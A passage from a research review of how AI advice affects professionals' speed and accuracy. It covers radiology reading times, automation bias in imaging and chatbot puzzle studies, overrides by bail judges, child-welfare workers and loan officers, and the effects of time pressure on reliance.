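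At Beijing Anzhen Hospital, the average chest report took 9.2 minutes before the hospital introduced AI, 8.5 in the first year afterwards and 6.6 in the second. Reports on other scans stayed at about 7.4 minutes, so the estimated saving from the AI was 0.7 minutes in the first year and 2.7 in the second. At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, chest reports went from 6.1 to 7.2 minutes in the only year available. The AI added an estimated 0.9 minutes there, but this could be due to chance.

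Liu and colleagues also estimate an increase of 0.86 minutes for the two hospitals together, which is probably misleading. Chest reports took longer at Anzhen than at Changgung, and Anzhen's share of them rose from 21% before the AI to 75% afterwards. Even if drafting times at both hospitals had stayed the same, the average for chest reports would have risen from about 6.7 minutes to 8.4. The analysis adjusts for general differences between the hospitals, but one adjustment per hospital cannot remove this effect, because chest scans took longer than other scans at Anzhen and less time at Changgung. The changing mix made the AI look worse than it was, which is the opposite of the bias that the German radiologists' choices would have produced.

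The saving was smaller at Erasmus Medical Center, a Dutch hospital. AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time* reports that the median reporting time for a chest CT fell by 14.6%, from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes, after the hospital introduced software for assessing lung nodules. The study covered 39,323 scans over a year before and a year after the change. Chest radiologists saved more, about 25%. *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time* (Hall, 2026) describes the study as retrospective. Its before-and-after comparison is weaker than the Beijing design because other changes at the hospital could have affected the times.

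The largest reductions in reporting time come from Changi General Hospital in Singapore. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), eight radiologists reported on 1,054 chest X-rays in the order they arrived, then did so again with AI after a four-week break. The AI put urgent cases first and listed its findings in a structured draft report for the radiologist to accept or reject. The median time from opening an X-ray to finishing the report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. It fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds for normal X-rays (90%) and from 3 minutes to 1.9 minutes for critical ones (36%).

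The study cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of the drafted report. The radiologists also used different systems in the two sessions, and the hospital's usual system seems to have recorded times only in whole minutes, so "2 minutes" is a rough figure. The study did not test whether the faster reports were as accurate, but the radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings in 47% of cases.

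Average turnaround time fell even more, from 876 minutes to 82. But the study timed every X-ray from the start of the radiologist's reporting session, so turnaround depends on the length of the session and does not measure how long patients waited. Putting urgent cases first probably doesn't explain the fall, because that makes other cases wait longer, and average turnaround for normal X-rays also fell, from 826 minutes to 88.

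### Pooling the studies

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, disagree about reading time. *Impact of human and artificial intelligence collaboration on workload reduction* (2024), the source of the 27% reduction already mentioned, covers 36 studies of many kinds of medical image. The 27% applies only to concurrent use, where the radiologist sees the AI's findings while reading the image.

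The newest meta-analysis, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026), covers only the detection of lung nodules on CT scans, and its results are far less certain. Concurrent use saved an average of 11 seconds per scan, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a saving of 499 seconds to a loss of 476, which is too imprecise to show whether the AI saves time. In second-reader use, where the radiologist reads the scan alone before seeing the AI's findings, the AI added 78 seconds, again with a confidence interval that includes zero. Singh and colleagues had not planned to study reading time when they registered their review, and they describe these results as exploratory. Radiologists did detect more nodules with the AI, by a factor of about 1.4.

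An earlier meta-analysis, *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, also found no significant difference in the time taken to read CT scans, but it pooled only four studies, whose results varied widely. A review of MRI scans for prostate cancer, *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, gives no average. In one of its studies AI cut the time from 170 seconds to 66, in another it made almost no difference (157 and 150 seconds), and in a third the time rose from 4.03 minutes to 4.66.

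Counting studies gives a more favourable impression. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* found 31 studies that reported on efficiency, of which 22 showed an improvement, seven no change and two a decline. However, this count gives a one-second saving the same weight as a ten-minute one, and it treats different measures of efficiency as equivalent.

The evidence that advice saves time is weaker when the advice comes as text. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of clinicians who used language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The clinicians took 0.4 minutes longer on average with the models, with a confidence interval from 4.2 minutes faster to 5.0 minutes slower. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who also worked with documents, saved almost no time even with his better AIs.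 Judges, loan officers and claims handlers also spend most of their time on documents and conversations, so the percentages from radiology may not apply to them.

### Why the results differ

Whether a machine's advice speeds up a decision depends partly on when the advice appears. In second-reader use, a radiologist does all her usual work and then goes through the AI's findings. This must take longer than working alone, unless she hurries the first reading because she expects help. In concurrent use, she sees the AI's findings during her reading, so they can replace some of her own searching and could save time.

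But the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Hardner, 2026) that detection software can also slow radiologists down, because they have to work out which of its findings are false. In a mammography study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, cited by Goh and colleagues, cases where the AI was wrong and the radiologist was right took 89 seconds on average, compared with 79 seconds for all cases.

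Triage, which means sorting cases by urgency or risk, can also save time by removing cases from a person's workload. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that radiologists would have 56.7% fewer examinations to read if they skipped the mammograms tagged as normal. Those examinations are quicker to read, so they account for only about 43% of the reading time, based on mean reading times in the AI group. The programme would still find more cancers than it did without AI, because of the safety net. But radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in normal-tagged examinations that nobody would have read.

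Other screening programmes have tested AI as a replacement for one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. This is also called a "second reader", although it has the opposite effect on workload from the second-reader use that Singh and colleagues describe. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* found that it halved the number of human readings. However, the AI and the remaining radiologist disagreed more often than two radiologists had, so arbitrations, in which somebody else settles the disagreement, rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at another. The study estimates that total reading time would fall by 40%, but this relies on an untested assumption that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

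The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found that AI's effect on arbitration ranged from a 21% fall to a 305% rise. Showing the AI's findings to both radiologists while they read did not reduce the number of readings, so any gain from that arrangement has to come from shorter decision times.

How much time AI saves also depends on how much paperwork it takes over. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, six radiologists looked for tumours on liver CT scans. When they had to report every lesion, AI cut the median time from 38 seconds to 30. When they had to report only suspicious lesions, the median barely changed, from 18 seconds to 17. The AI seems to have been more useful for listing harmless lesions than for deciding which ones were dangerous. Similarly, drafted reports may explain much of the time saved at Changi. AuntMinnie's *AI model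 saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* describes another hospital trial, a non-randomised one, in which AI-drafted reports saved radiologists 63 hours of documentation.

Laboratory results may also differ from clinical ones because the cases are different. Half of the women in the Singapore mammography study had cancer, compared with about six in 1,000 in the German programme. Since the AI saved more time on healthy women, the average saving in real screening could be closer to 18 seconds than the Singapore averages suggest. But a radiologist at work may also have to compare earlier scans, answer questions from colleagues and write a full report. If the AI doesn't shorten these tasks, saving 18 seconds will make a much smaller difference as a share of her working day.

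### Is the saved time spent on harder cases?

Eisemann and colleagues suggest that reading normal mammograms quickly lets radiologists allocate their time better. If so, radiologists should spend longer on difficult cases with AI than without it. The German study does not show whether they do, because the 99 seconds they spent on safety-net examinations may be no more than they would have spent without AI.

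There is no sign of such a shift when the same people read the same cases with and without AI. In the Singapore mammography study, every group spent less time on women with cancer when using AI, from about 4 seconds less for senior residents to 16 seconds less for junior residents. At Changi, the median time for critical X-rays fell by about a minute, although there were only 28.

Neither study was a fair test, however, because the radiologists had a fixed set of cases but no fixed amount of time to divide between them. Finishing the easy cases quickly didn't give them a reason to spend longer on the rest. In a hospital with a queue, they might use the saved time for a difficult scan, the next patient or a break. Researchers would need to log whole shifts to find out. AuntMinnie's report on Erasmus says the software could save the hospital about half a full-time radiologist's work a year,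 but this figure holds only if savings of three minutes at a time add up to hours that somebody can use.

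## Do people follow the machine when it is wrong?

People often follow wrong recommendations, including some they could have recognised as wrong. They also reject many correct ones, and the same person can make both mistakes. The clearest evidence of overreliance comes from experiments in which researchers control how often the machine is wrong. In studies of people at work, overrides are common, but few of the judges in the best-known study did better than the machine by overriding it.

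### Errors in medical images

The most dramatic figures come from the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong. The radiologists had to put each mammogram in a category of BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Sánchez reports how often they chose the correct category:

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
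|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists got only two or three of the 12 misleading cases right, on average. The very experienced ones got five or six.

The 60-point gap in the first row is larger than the harm from bad advice, because it compares accuracy under wrong suggestions with accuracy under right ones, rather than with accuracy under none. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly by themselves, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

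In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists examine 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. The radiologists read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial detection software and once without. In each session they had the software for only half of the scans, so practice can't explain the results as easily as in the Singapore mammography study. Kim and colleagues chose the scans so that half would contain a false alarm the software had actually made, such as marking a harmless loop in a vessel as an aneurysm.

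The table gives the results without and then with the software. The first two rows cover only the places where the software raised a false alarm, which each group judged 30 times:

| | Residents (3) | Radiologists (3) | Neuroradiologists (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated "certainly not an aneurysm" | 19 → 7 | 18 → 14 | 19 → 19 |
| Follow-up MRI recommended | 9 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 8 → 6 |
| Aneurysms found | 69% → 100% | 97% → 97% | 94% → 97% |
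| Specificity (healthy patients cleared) | 81% → 66% | 70% → 79% | 88% → 94% |
| Seconds per scan | 228 → 164 | 157 → 126 | 154 → 118 |

All three groups became 19% to 28% faster, but only the residents became significantly more suspicious of harmless vessels. The neuroradiologists saved 23% of their time and were as sure as before that the falsely flagged vessels were harmless. Faster reading is therefore a poor sign of overreliance. However, the times are averages over all the scans, so they don't show whether anyone slowed down at a false alarm.

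A resident who moves from "certainly not" to "likely not" after seeing a flag hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since a flag from good software should raise her suspicion a little. The extra MRI recommendations are better evidence of overreliance, because the patients would have had scans they didn't need. But the residents also found every aneurysm with the software, after missing almost a third without it. Kim and colleagues deliberately included ten scans with an aneurysm that the software had found, so the study probably overstates this gain.

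False alarms would be far more common in practice. About 20 in every 1,000 people have an aneurysm. If software flags 19 of them and a tenth of the other 980, then 98 of its 117 flags, more than four in five, are false alarms. Even slight overreliance on the flags could lead to many unnecessary tests.

Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a flag from the software even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk. Better knowledge of the software's errors wouldn't change their behaviour, because they would already suspect the flag was wrong.

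People can also rely on the absence of a flag. Many radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study assumed the software's makers had tuned it to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about aneurysms it might miss. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Skitka found the same kind of omission error in her simulated flights. The mammogram experiment had a small sample and included far more AI errors than readers would normally see.

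People also make these mistakes when they believe the advice comes from a human expert. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same wrong advice, which the researchers attributed to an AI for some and to a human expert for others. Accuracy fell about equally in both groups.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Chatbots give an answer and an argument for it, which may be harder to dismiss than a box on a scan. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people use such answers in three experiments with 1,372 participants. Each participant tried seven puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost $11 together, and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen. Many people answer that the pen costs $1, but it costs 50 cents.

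Participants with access to the chatbot could consult it or ignore it. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with the chatbot opened it for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

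The 80% exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway. Without it, participants got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The change in accuracy is a better measure:

| Share of puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
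| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In Study 1, access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 points. This average includes people who never opened it. If the chatbot affected only those who did, their accuracy fell by about 27 points.

Access to the chatbot probably helped people overall, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People were 71.0% accurate when it was right and 31.5% accurate when it was wrong, which averages to about 51%, compared with 45.8% for people without it. Right answers often corrected people's mistakes, while wrong answers often repeated mistakes they would have made anyway. People also rated their confidence higher with the chatbot (77 out of 100) than without it (65), and those who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

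Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for this behaviour, adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and goes on reasoning. However, people's answers alone can't show how much they thought. Some participants may have read the chatbot's explanation, tried to check it and found it convincing. Participants also had no particular reason to expect a well-known chatbot to fail on half of a set of short puzzles.

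In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit reduced unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, and accuracy with the chatbot from 51.9% to 38.9%. It didn't make people open the chatbot more often (50% of puzzles, against 54% without a limit) or follow more of its wrong answers (72% against 75%).

A correct chatbot seems to have raised accuracy by about as much with a time limit as without one, so hurried people still did worse than people with plenty of time. Combining all three experiments, Shaw and Nave estimate that the limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points, both without the chatbot and with a correct one. They still conclude that a correct chatbot "buffers" people against time pressure, and frequent users did solve 71% of the puzzles under the limit when it was right.

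In the third experiment, 238 of 450 participants received 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and immediately learned whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. They were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than simply less trusting of the chatbot.

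Participants who received both money and feedback became much better at solving the puzzles alone. When the chatbot was wrong, they scored 19 points lower than they did unaided, compared with 12 points lower for the group without incentives, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. Their average score with the chatbot, 63.3%, was about the same as without it. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, we can't tell which made them more careful.

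### Good advice that people don't use

In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the 227 radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average and made them about 4% slower.

Each radiologist read X-rays under four conditions, with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history reduced their average error by 4%. The AI had only the X-ray, so the radiologists had useful information that it lacked. Someone who combined both sources perfectly would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

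Seeing the AI's probability reduced the average gap between its estimate and the radiologists' by 18%, so a gap of 20 points would shrink to about 16. Open distrust doesn't seem to explain why the radiologists changed their estimates so little. They had studied 50 examples of the AI's output and read about its performance, and only 16% called it inaccurate in a survey afterwards.

The average also combines gains and losses in accuracy. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. The AI also made them more accurate when they were unsure, and less accurate when they were already confident that nothing was wrong.

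A trial of open-ended diagnosis had a similar result. According to Sánchez, 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with the language model GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians must have left much of the model's ability unused, although the trial did not show whether they rejected good answers or asked poor questions.

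### How radiologists combine the AI's evidence with their own

Agarwal and colleagues explain their results with an equation for how a radiologist revises her estimate. Leaving out a constant, it is:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The terms have the following meanings:

- The final odds are the odds of disease that she reports after seeing the AI's output.
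- Her own odds are those she would report from the X-ray, and the clinical history if she has it, without the AI.
- The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times as likely its output is when the disease is present as when it is absent.
- b is the weight she gives to the AI's evidence, and d is the weight she gives to her own. Both are 1 for someone who reasons perfectly.

When both weights are 1, the equation multiplies her own odds by the strength of the AI's evidence, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. In automation neglect, b is smaller than d, and in automation bias, b is larger than d.

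Agarwal and colleagues estimate that b is 0.26 and d is 0.87. With these values, AI evidence that should multiply the odds by 4 multiplies them by only about 1.4 (4^0.26). A radiologist who should move from 20% to 50% reports about 30%.

Automation neglect alone can't make a person's decisions worse, because she still adjusts her judgement in the right direction, just not far enough. If that partial adjustment changes her decision, the full adjustment would have changed it in the same way.

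The harm comes from a radiologist treating the AI's evidence as independent of her own. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease, and she sees a faint shadow and raises her estimate for this patient to 30%. The AI also estimates 30%, based on the same shadow. If it detected nothing she missed, its estimate gives her no new information, and she should stay at 30%.

But an AI output of 30% is well above the usual 10%, and if she treats it as separate evidence, it multiplies her odds by almost 4. That would move her to 62% if she gave the evidence full weight, and to 38% even if she gave it a weight of only 0.26. Both figures are above the 33% threshold for follow-up, which comes from the typical radiologist in the study regarding a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm. She therefore orders a test for a patient she would have sent home without the AI, because she has counted the same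 shadow twice.

A radiologist can even change her estimate in the wrong direction. If the AI usually shows about 50% on X-rays that look this suspicious to her, then 30% is reassuring and should lower her estimate. But if she compares it only with the 10% average, she will raise her estimate. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates where a perfect reasoner would have lowered them.

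The equation also predicts where advice should help and where it should harm. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings into three groups and measured how far the radiologists' probabilities were from the expert panel's verdict:

| What double counting does to the AI's evidence | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too strong | 24.7% | −11.1 points |
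| Right direction, but too strong | 53.8% | +3.3 points |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | +4.3 points |

These changes add up to almost exactly zero when weighted by group size, because the AI helped a lot in a quarter of the readings and did a little harm in the rest.

The estimates of b and d come from the 68 radiologists who read the same X-rays with and without AI. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis, but they tested models in which radiologists allow for the overlap, and these fitted the data worse. The model also shows why the same person can rely on AI both too much and too little. These radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the weight they should have, and still let it mislead them when it repeated what they had already seen.

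### Are overrides wise?

The only information the radiologists in the experiment had that the AI lacked was the patient's clinical history. Judges and caseworkers can learn about circumstances that no database records by talking to people, so they may have better reasons than the radiologists did to override a recommendation.

It is hard to tell whether people override an algorithm wisely. If a judge jails a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether he would have come back for his trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods for this problem and applied them to bail decisions in a US city. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy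 and fairness. These judges seem to have used more relevant private information and reacted less strongly to salient events, though Angelova and colleagues call the evidence for this suggestive.

A judge may also follow or reject advice for reasons other than accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. She suggests that a recommendation changes how risky a decision is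 for the judge, which would fit the radiologists' worries about legal risk. A judge who releases somebody on the algorithm's advice can point to that advice if things go wrong.

Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls about possible maltreatment and decide which families to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a software fault caused the system to show them some wrong scores. Screeners were more likely to override the recommendation when the score was wrong. They could compare the score with the caller's account, which may have helped them notice that something was wrong.

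Experience seems to matter too. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool existed. That alone does not show that the senior workers were right to deviate. But *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with hundreds of social workers in child protective services, concludes that human oversight of an algorithm can improve efficiency and equity.

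In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, a rare record of how such decisions are made. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they seldom changed their decision to match it, saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history or didn't know the context. Eiermann and colleagues found no opposition to algorithms on principle.

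Caseworkers may be wise to ignore middling scores, since mid-range outputs made the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study perform worse. But a middling score is still informative when a family seems very dangerous, because one would expect a high score. The caseworkers' complaints about missing context could be accurate and still serve as an excuse for ignoring every score they disagreed with. The transcripts don't show which decisions turned out well, so they are not enough to tell a good reason from an excuse.

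Overrides are easier to evaluate when their results can be measured in money. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 to mid-2023, its AI decided on all applications without human involvement. But regulators had capped interest rates, so the AI could no longer offset a high risk with a high rate, and it was rejecting too many applicants. The company then hired loan officers, who make the final decision after reading the AI's report and interviewing the applicant for about half an hour.

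The officers often overrode the AI, which had recommended rejecting 61% of the loans they approved in 2024. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each approved loan with the profit they calculated it would have made on the AI's terms. On average, the officers' decisions earned less, by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The median difference was close to zero, and the officers did better than the AI in 52% of cases.

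The officers did better when their written comments contained more "soft" information, such as whether the borrower's family would help with repayment or the reason for a lawsuit. They did worse when they had personal connections to the borrower or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also contributed less when applications were complex and, to a smaller extent, when they were tired. These are correlations, and the data cover only approved loans, which leaves out cases where an officer wisely refused a borrower whom the AI would have accepted.

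### Why the findings differ

Experiments with planted errors give people many more chances to overrely than to underrely, compared with most work. The first chatbot experiment shows how much this matters. Its participants accepted 80% of wrong answers and rejected 7% of right ones. If they behaved in the same way with a more accurate chatbot, 1,000 consultations would produce roughly these mistakes:

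| Chatbot's accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 399 | 37 |
| 95% | 40 | 69 |

People with the same habits can seem to rely far too much on a poor chatbot and mostly too little on a good one. They might check even less if they met fewer errors, so the 80% could rise. But a high rate of accepting planted errors doesn't show that overreliance is the more common mistake in ordinary use. It may still be the more harmful mistake, if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

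The task affects how easily people can notice an error. A neuroradiologist can see that a flagged vessel is a harmless loop. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment received a category for the whole mammogram, so they had no specific spot to check. This may be why the most experienced readers resisted false alarms in one study and followed many wrong suggestions in the other, though the studies also had different error rates.

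Experience protected people from the machine's errors in both imaging studies, but it doesn't reliably do so elsewhere. A later analysis of the chest X-ray data, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that neither a radiologist's characteristics nor her unaided accuracy predicted whether she would benefit from the AI. Most bail judges override the algorithm badly despite deciding many cases, possibly because they never find out what the defendants they detained would have done if released, and so can't learn from those mistakes.

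Private information is useful only if people can tell when it should change the decision. The best judges and the loan officers with detailed comments seem to have done this, and so did the hotline screeners when the scores were wrong. But a judge who overreacts to a striking fact that the algorithm doesn't have about a defendant will do worse than one who never heard it.

Incentives change how people use advice, but not always for the better. The chatbot users who received money and feedback became more selective. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance to win $120 for accuracy, without telling them after each case whether they were right, and found no significant difference. This suggests the feedback may have mattered more than the money, though puzzles and X-rays are very different tasks. Judges near an election had a strong incentive to avoid blame, which differs from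 an incentive to be accurate.

In July 2024, the Chinese lender began to count defaults explicitly when it evaluated loan officers. Soft information then added more to profits, and most conflicts of interest did less damage. But complexity and tiredness reduced the officers' contribution more than before, perhaps because the officers had to think harder about each loan under the new rules.

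## What do deadlines and heavy workloads do to reliance?

The Chinese lender's officers added less to the AI's decisions when they were tired, and a deadline or a long queue might affect people similarly. In most experiments, people rely more on a machine's advice when they are under time pressure, but the effect is often small, and in some experiments they rely on it less. People also don't always use the advice to work faster.

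A deadline limits the time a worker can spend on a single case. If she has a heavy workload but no deadline, she can take longer, but other people wait while she thinks. If she spends five more seconds on one customer while six others are in the queue, she adds 35 seconds of waiting in total, compared with five seconds if nobody else is there. Each check therefore adds more waiting when the queue is long, which gives her good reason to check less.

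### Jokes for a queue of customers

Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, measured whether people follow an algorithm's advice and how quickly they do so. Roughly 400 participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, played customer service workers who recommend jokes. Simulated customers arrived in real time, each with ratings for four jokes on a scale from −10 to 10. The participant had to pick which of eight other jokes the customer would like most. The algorithm made its pick using the same four ratings and a database of other people's tastes. One click revealed and selected that pick, and the participant could then submit it or choose a different joke.

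Participants worked for five rounds of five minutes each. They earned more if customers liked the jokes and got them quickly, counting time in the queue. In the high-load version, a customer arrived every eight seconds on average, so 37 or 38 arrived in a typical round. A participant who spent ten seconds on each customer could serve at most 30, and earned nothing for those still waiting when the round ended.

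Snyder and colleagues varied how fast customers arrived, and gave participants a superior algorithm, an inferior one or none. Participants were more willing to use the algorithm's advice when the load was high and when the algorithm was the superior one. Compared with participants who had no algorithm, those with the superior one recommended better jokes and those with the inferior one recommended slightly worse jokes.

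Participants were faster than those without an algorithm, however, only if they had both a high load and the superior algorithm. Speed was measured as "throughput time", which in operations research usually means the time from a customer's arrival to the end of the service, so it is a turnaround time in this report's terms. But decision time seems to have fallen too, because participants with both the high load and the superior algorithm also served customers more quickly than other participants did when they used the advice.

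Everyone would have gained from working faster, including people with a short queue. Many seem to have followed the advice but still spent time deciding whether to. This could explain why advice improved quality more readily than speed. A participant gets a better joke as soon as she follows a good algorithm, but she saves time only if she also stops deliberating over whether to follow it. An organisation that gives busy staff a poor algorithm could get slightly worse decisions and no gain in speed.

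The participants with a high load and the superior algorithm worked especially fast in the later rounds, when they increasingly accepted the advice by default. This could be an effect of pressure or of experience, because they had also served more customers by then. In an earlier version of the study, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), Snyder and colleagues found that the effect of load on reliance grew over time, and attributed this to the extra experience and feedback that busy participants had received. Separating pressure from experience would require comparing busy and quiet participants after the same number of customers instead of the same number of minutes.

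The earlier version also tested ways of teaching people about the algorithm, and these increased reliance without any change in the queue. Abstract descriptions of the algorithm's benefits worked particularly well. So a heavy workload may increase reliance at least partly because people learn that the algorithm is good, which a short explanation can also teach them.

### A ten-second countdown for pathologists

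Professionals also seem to give more weight to advice when they are in a hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. Each person judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each session, a countdown limited them to ten seconds per image for half of the images.

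The average weight of advice rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the measure that always lies between 0 and 1. With these averages, a pathologist who estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at about 30% without the countdown and 31% with it, still well short of the AI's estimate.

Even this small rise may not be entirely due to the advice. The pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, and a person who judges the same image twice will give somewhat different answers. The measure counts any such change as a response to the AI. If hurried estimates vary more, the measured weight could rise even if people paid no more attention to the advice. A control group that judged the images twice without AI would show how large this effect is.

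Without the AI, the countdown raised the average distance between people's estimates and the correct percentage from 13.6 to 15.3 points, a difference that is significant only in a one-sided test. With the AI, the average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. The advice therefore improved accuracy overall and may also have reduced the effect of time pressure, but the experiment was too small to establish the second effect.

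Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often someone switched from a right answer to a wrong one that the AI supported. They treated an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for a type of DNA test. These reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 judgements (about 7%) in each case. The estimates involved were further from the truth with the countdown, off by 27.8 points on average compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with only 19 cases on each side and a wide spread of errors, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

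Pathologists gave the AI's advice less weight when they had more experience or were more confident in their unaided estimate. The model used four categories of experience, from less than five years to more than 15, and each step up lowered the weight of advice by 0.06. The most experienced pathologists therefore gave the AI about 0.18 less weight than the least experienced, although only two participants were in the lowest category. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, lowered the weight by 0.03.

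Each extra point of confidence in an estimate made with the AI was associated with a 0.08 increase in the weight people gave its advice. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that confident people may be less careful about advice. But agreeing with the AI may also make people feel more confident, in which case the reliance causes the confidence.

Rosbach and colleagues point out that a countdown differs from normal laboratory work, where the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting. A pathologist with many cases waiting can spend 40 seconds on a difficult image and make up the time on easy ones, but a countdown doesn't allow this.

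### Advice before or after a first answer

People in a hurry may respond differently to advice depending on whether they see it before they have formed a view. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested this with logic puzzles in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Lay participants saw a sick alien's symptoms and a set of rules, and had to work out which medicine treated the most symptoms. The best medicine scored 1 point, a less effective one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time and each of the other two kinds 20% of the time, so it would have averaged 0.70 points by itself.

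Participants were split into four groups. One had no AI. The second saw the AI's recommendation, with a short explanation, before answering. The third answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answers. The fourth got a random mix of these three conditions. Participants under time pressure also saw how much of the session was left and a 60-second timer for each alien. The timer turned orange and then red, but nothing happened if they ran over.

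The clearest results come from the second of two experiments, in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without any. Each cell gives the result without timers and then with them. Overreliance here means giving the AI's answer when that answer was wrong or second-best:

| | Average score | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | n/a |
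| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after own answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mix | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

Without timers, it made little difference when people saw the advice. With timers, people who saw the advice before answering were about 14 seconds faster than those who answered first and then saw it. They also followed much more of the bad advice, but their average score was about the same. One reason is that half of the bad recommendations were second-best medicines, which still earned half a point.

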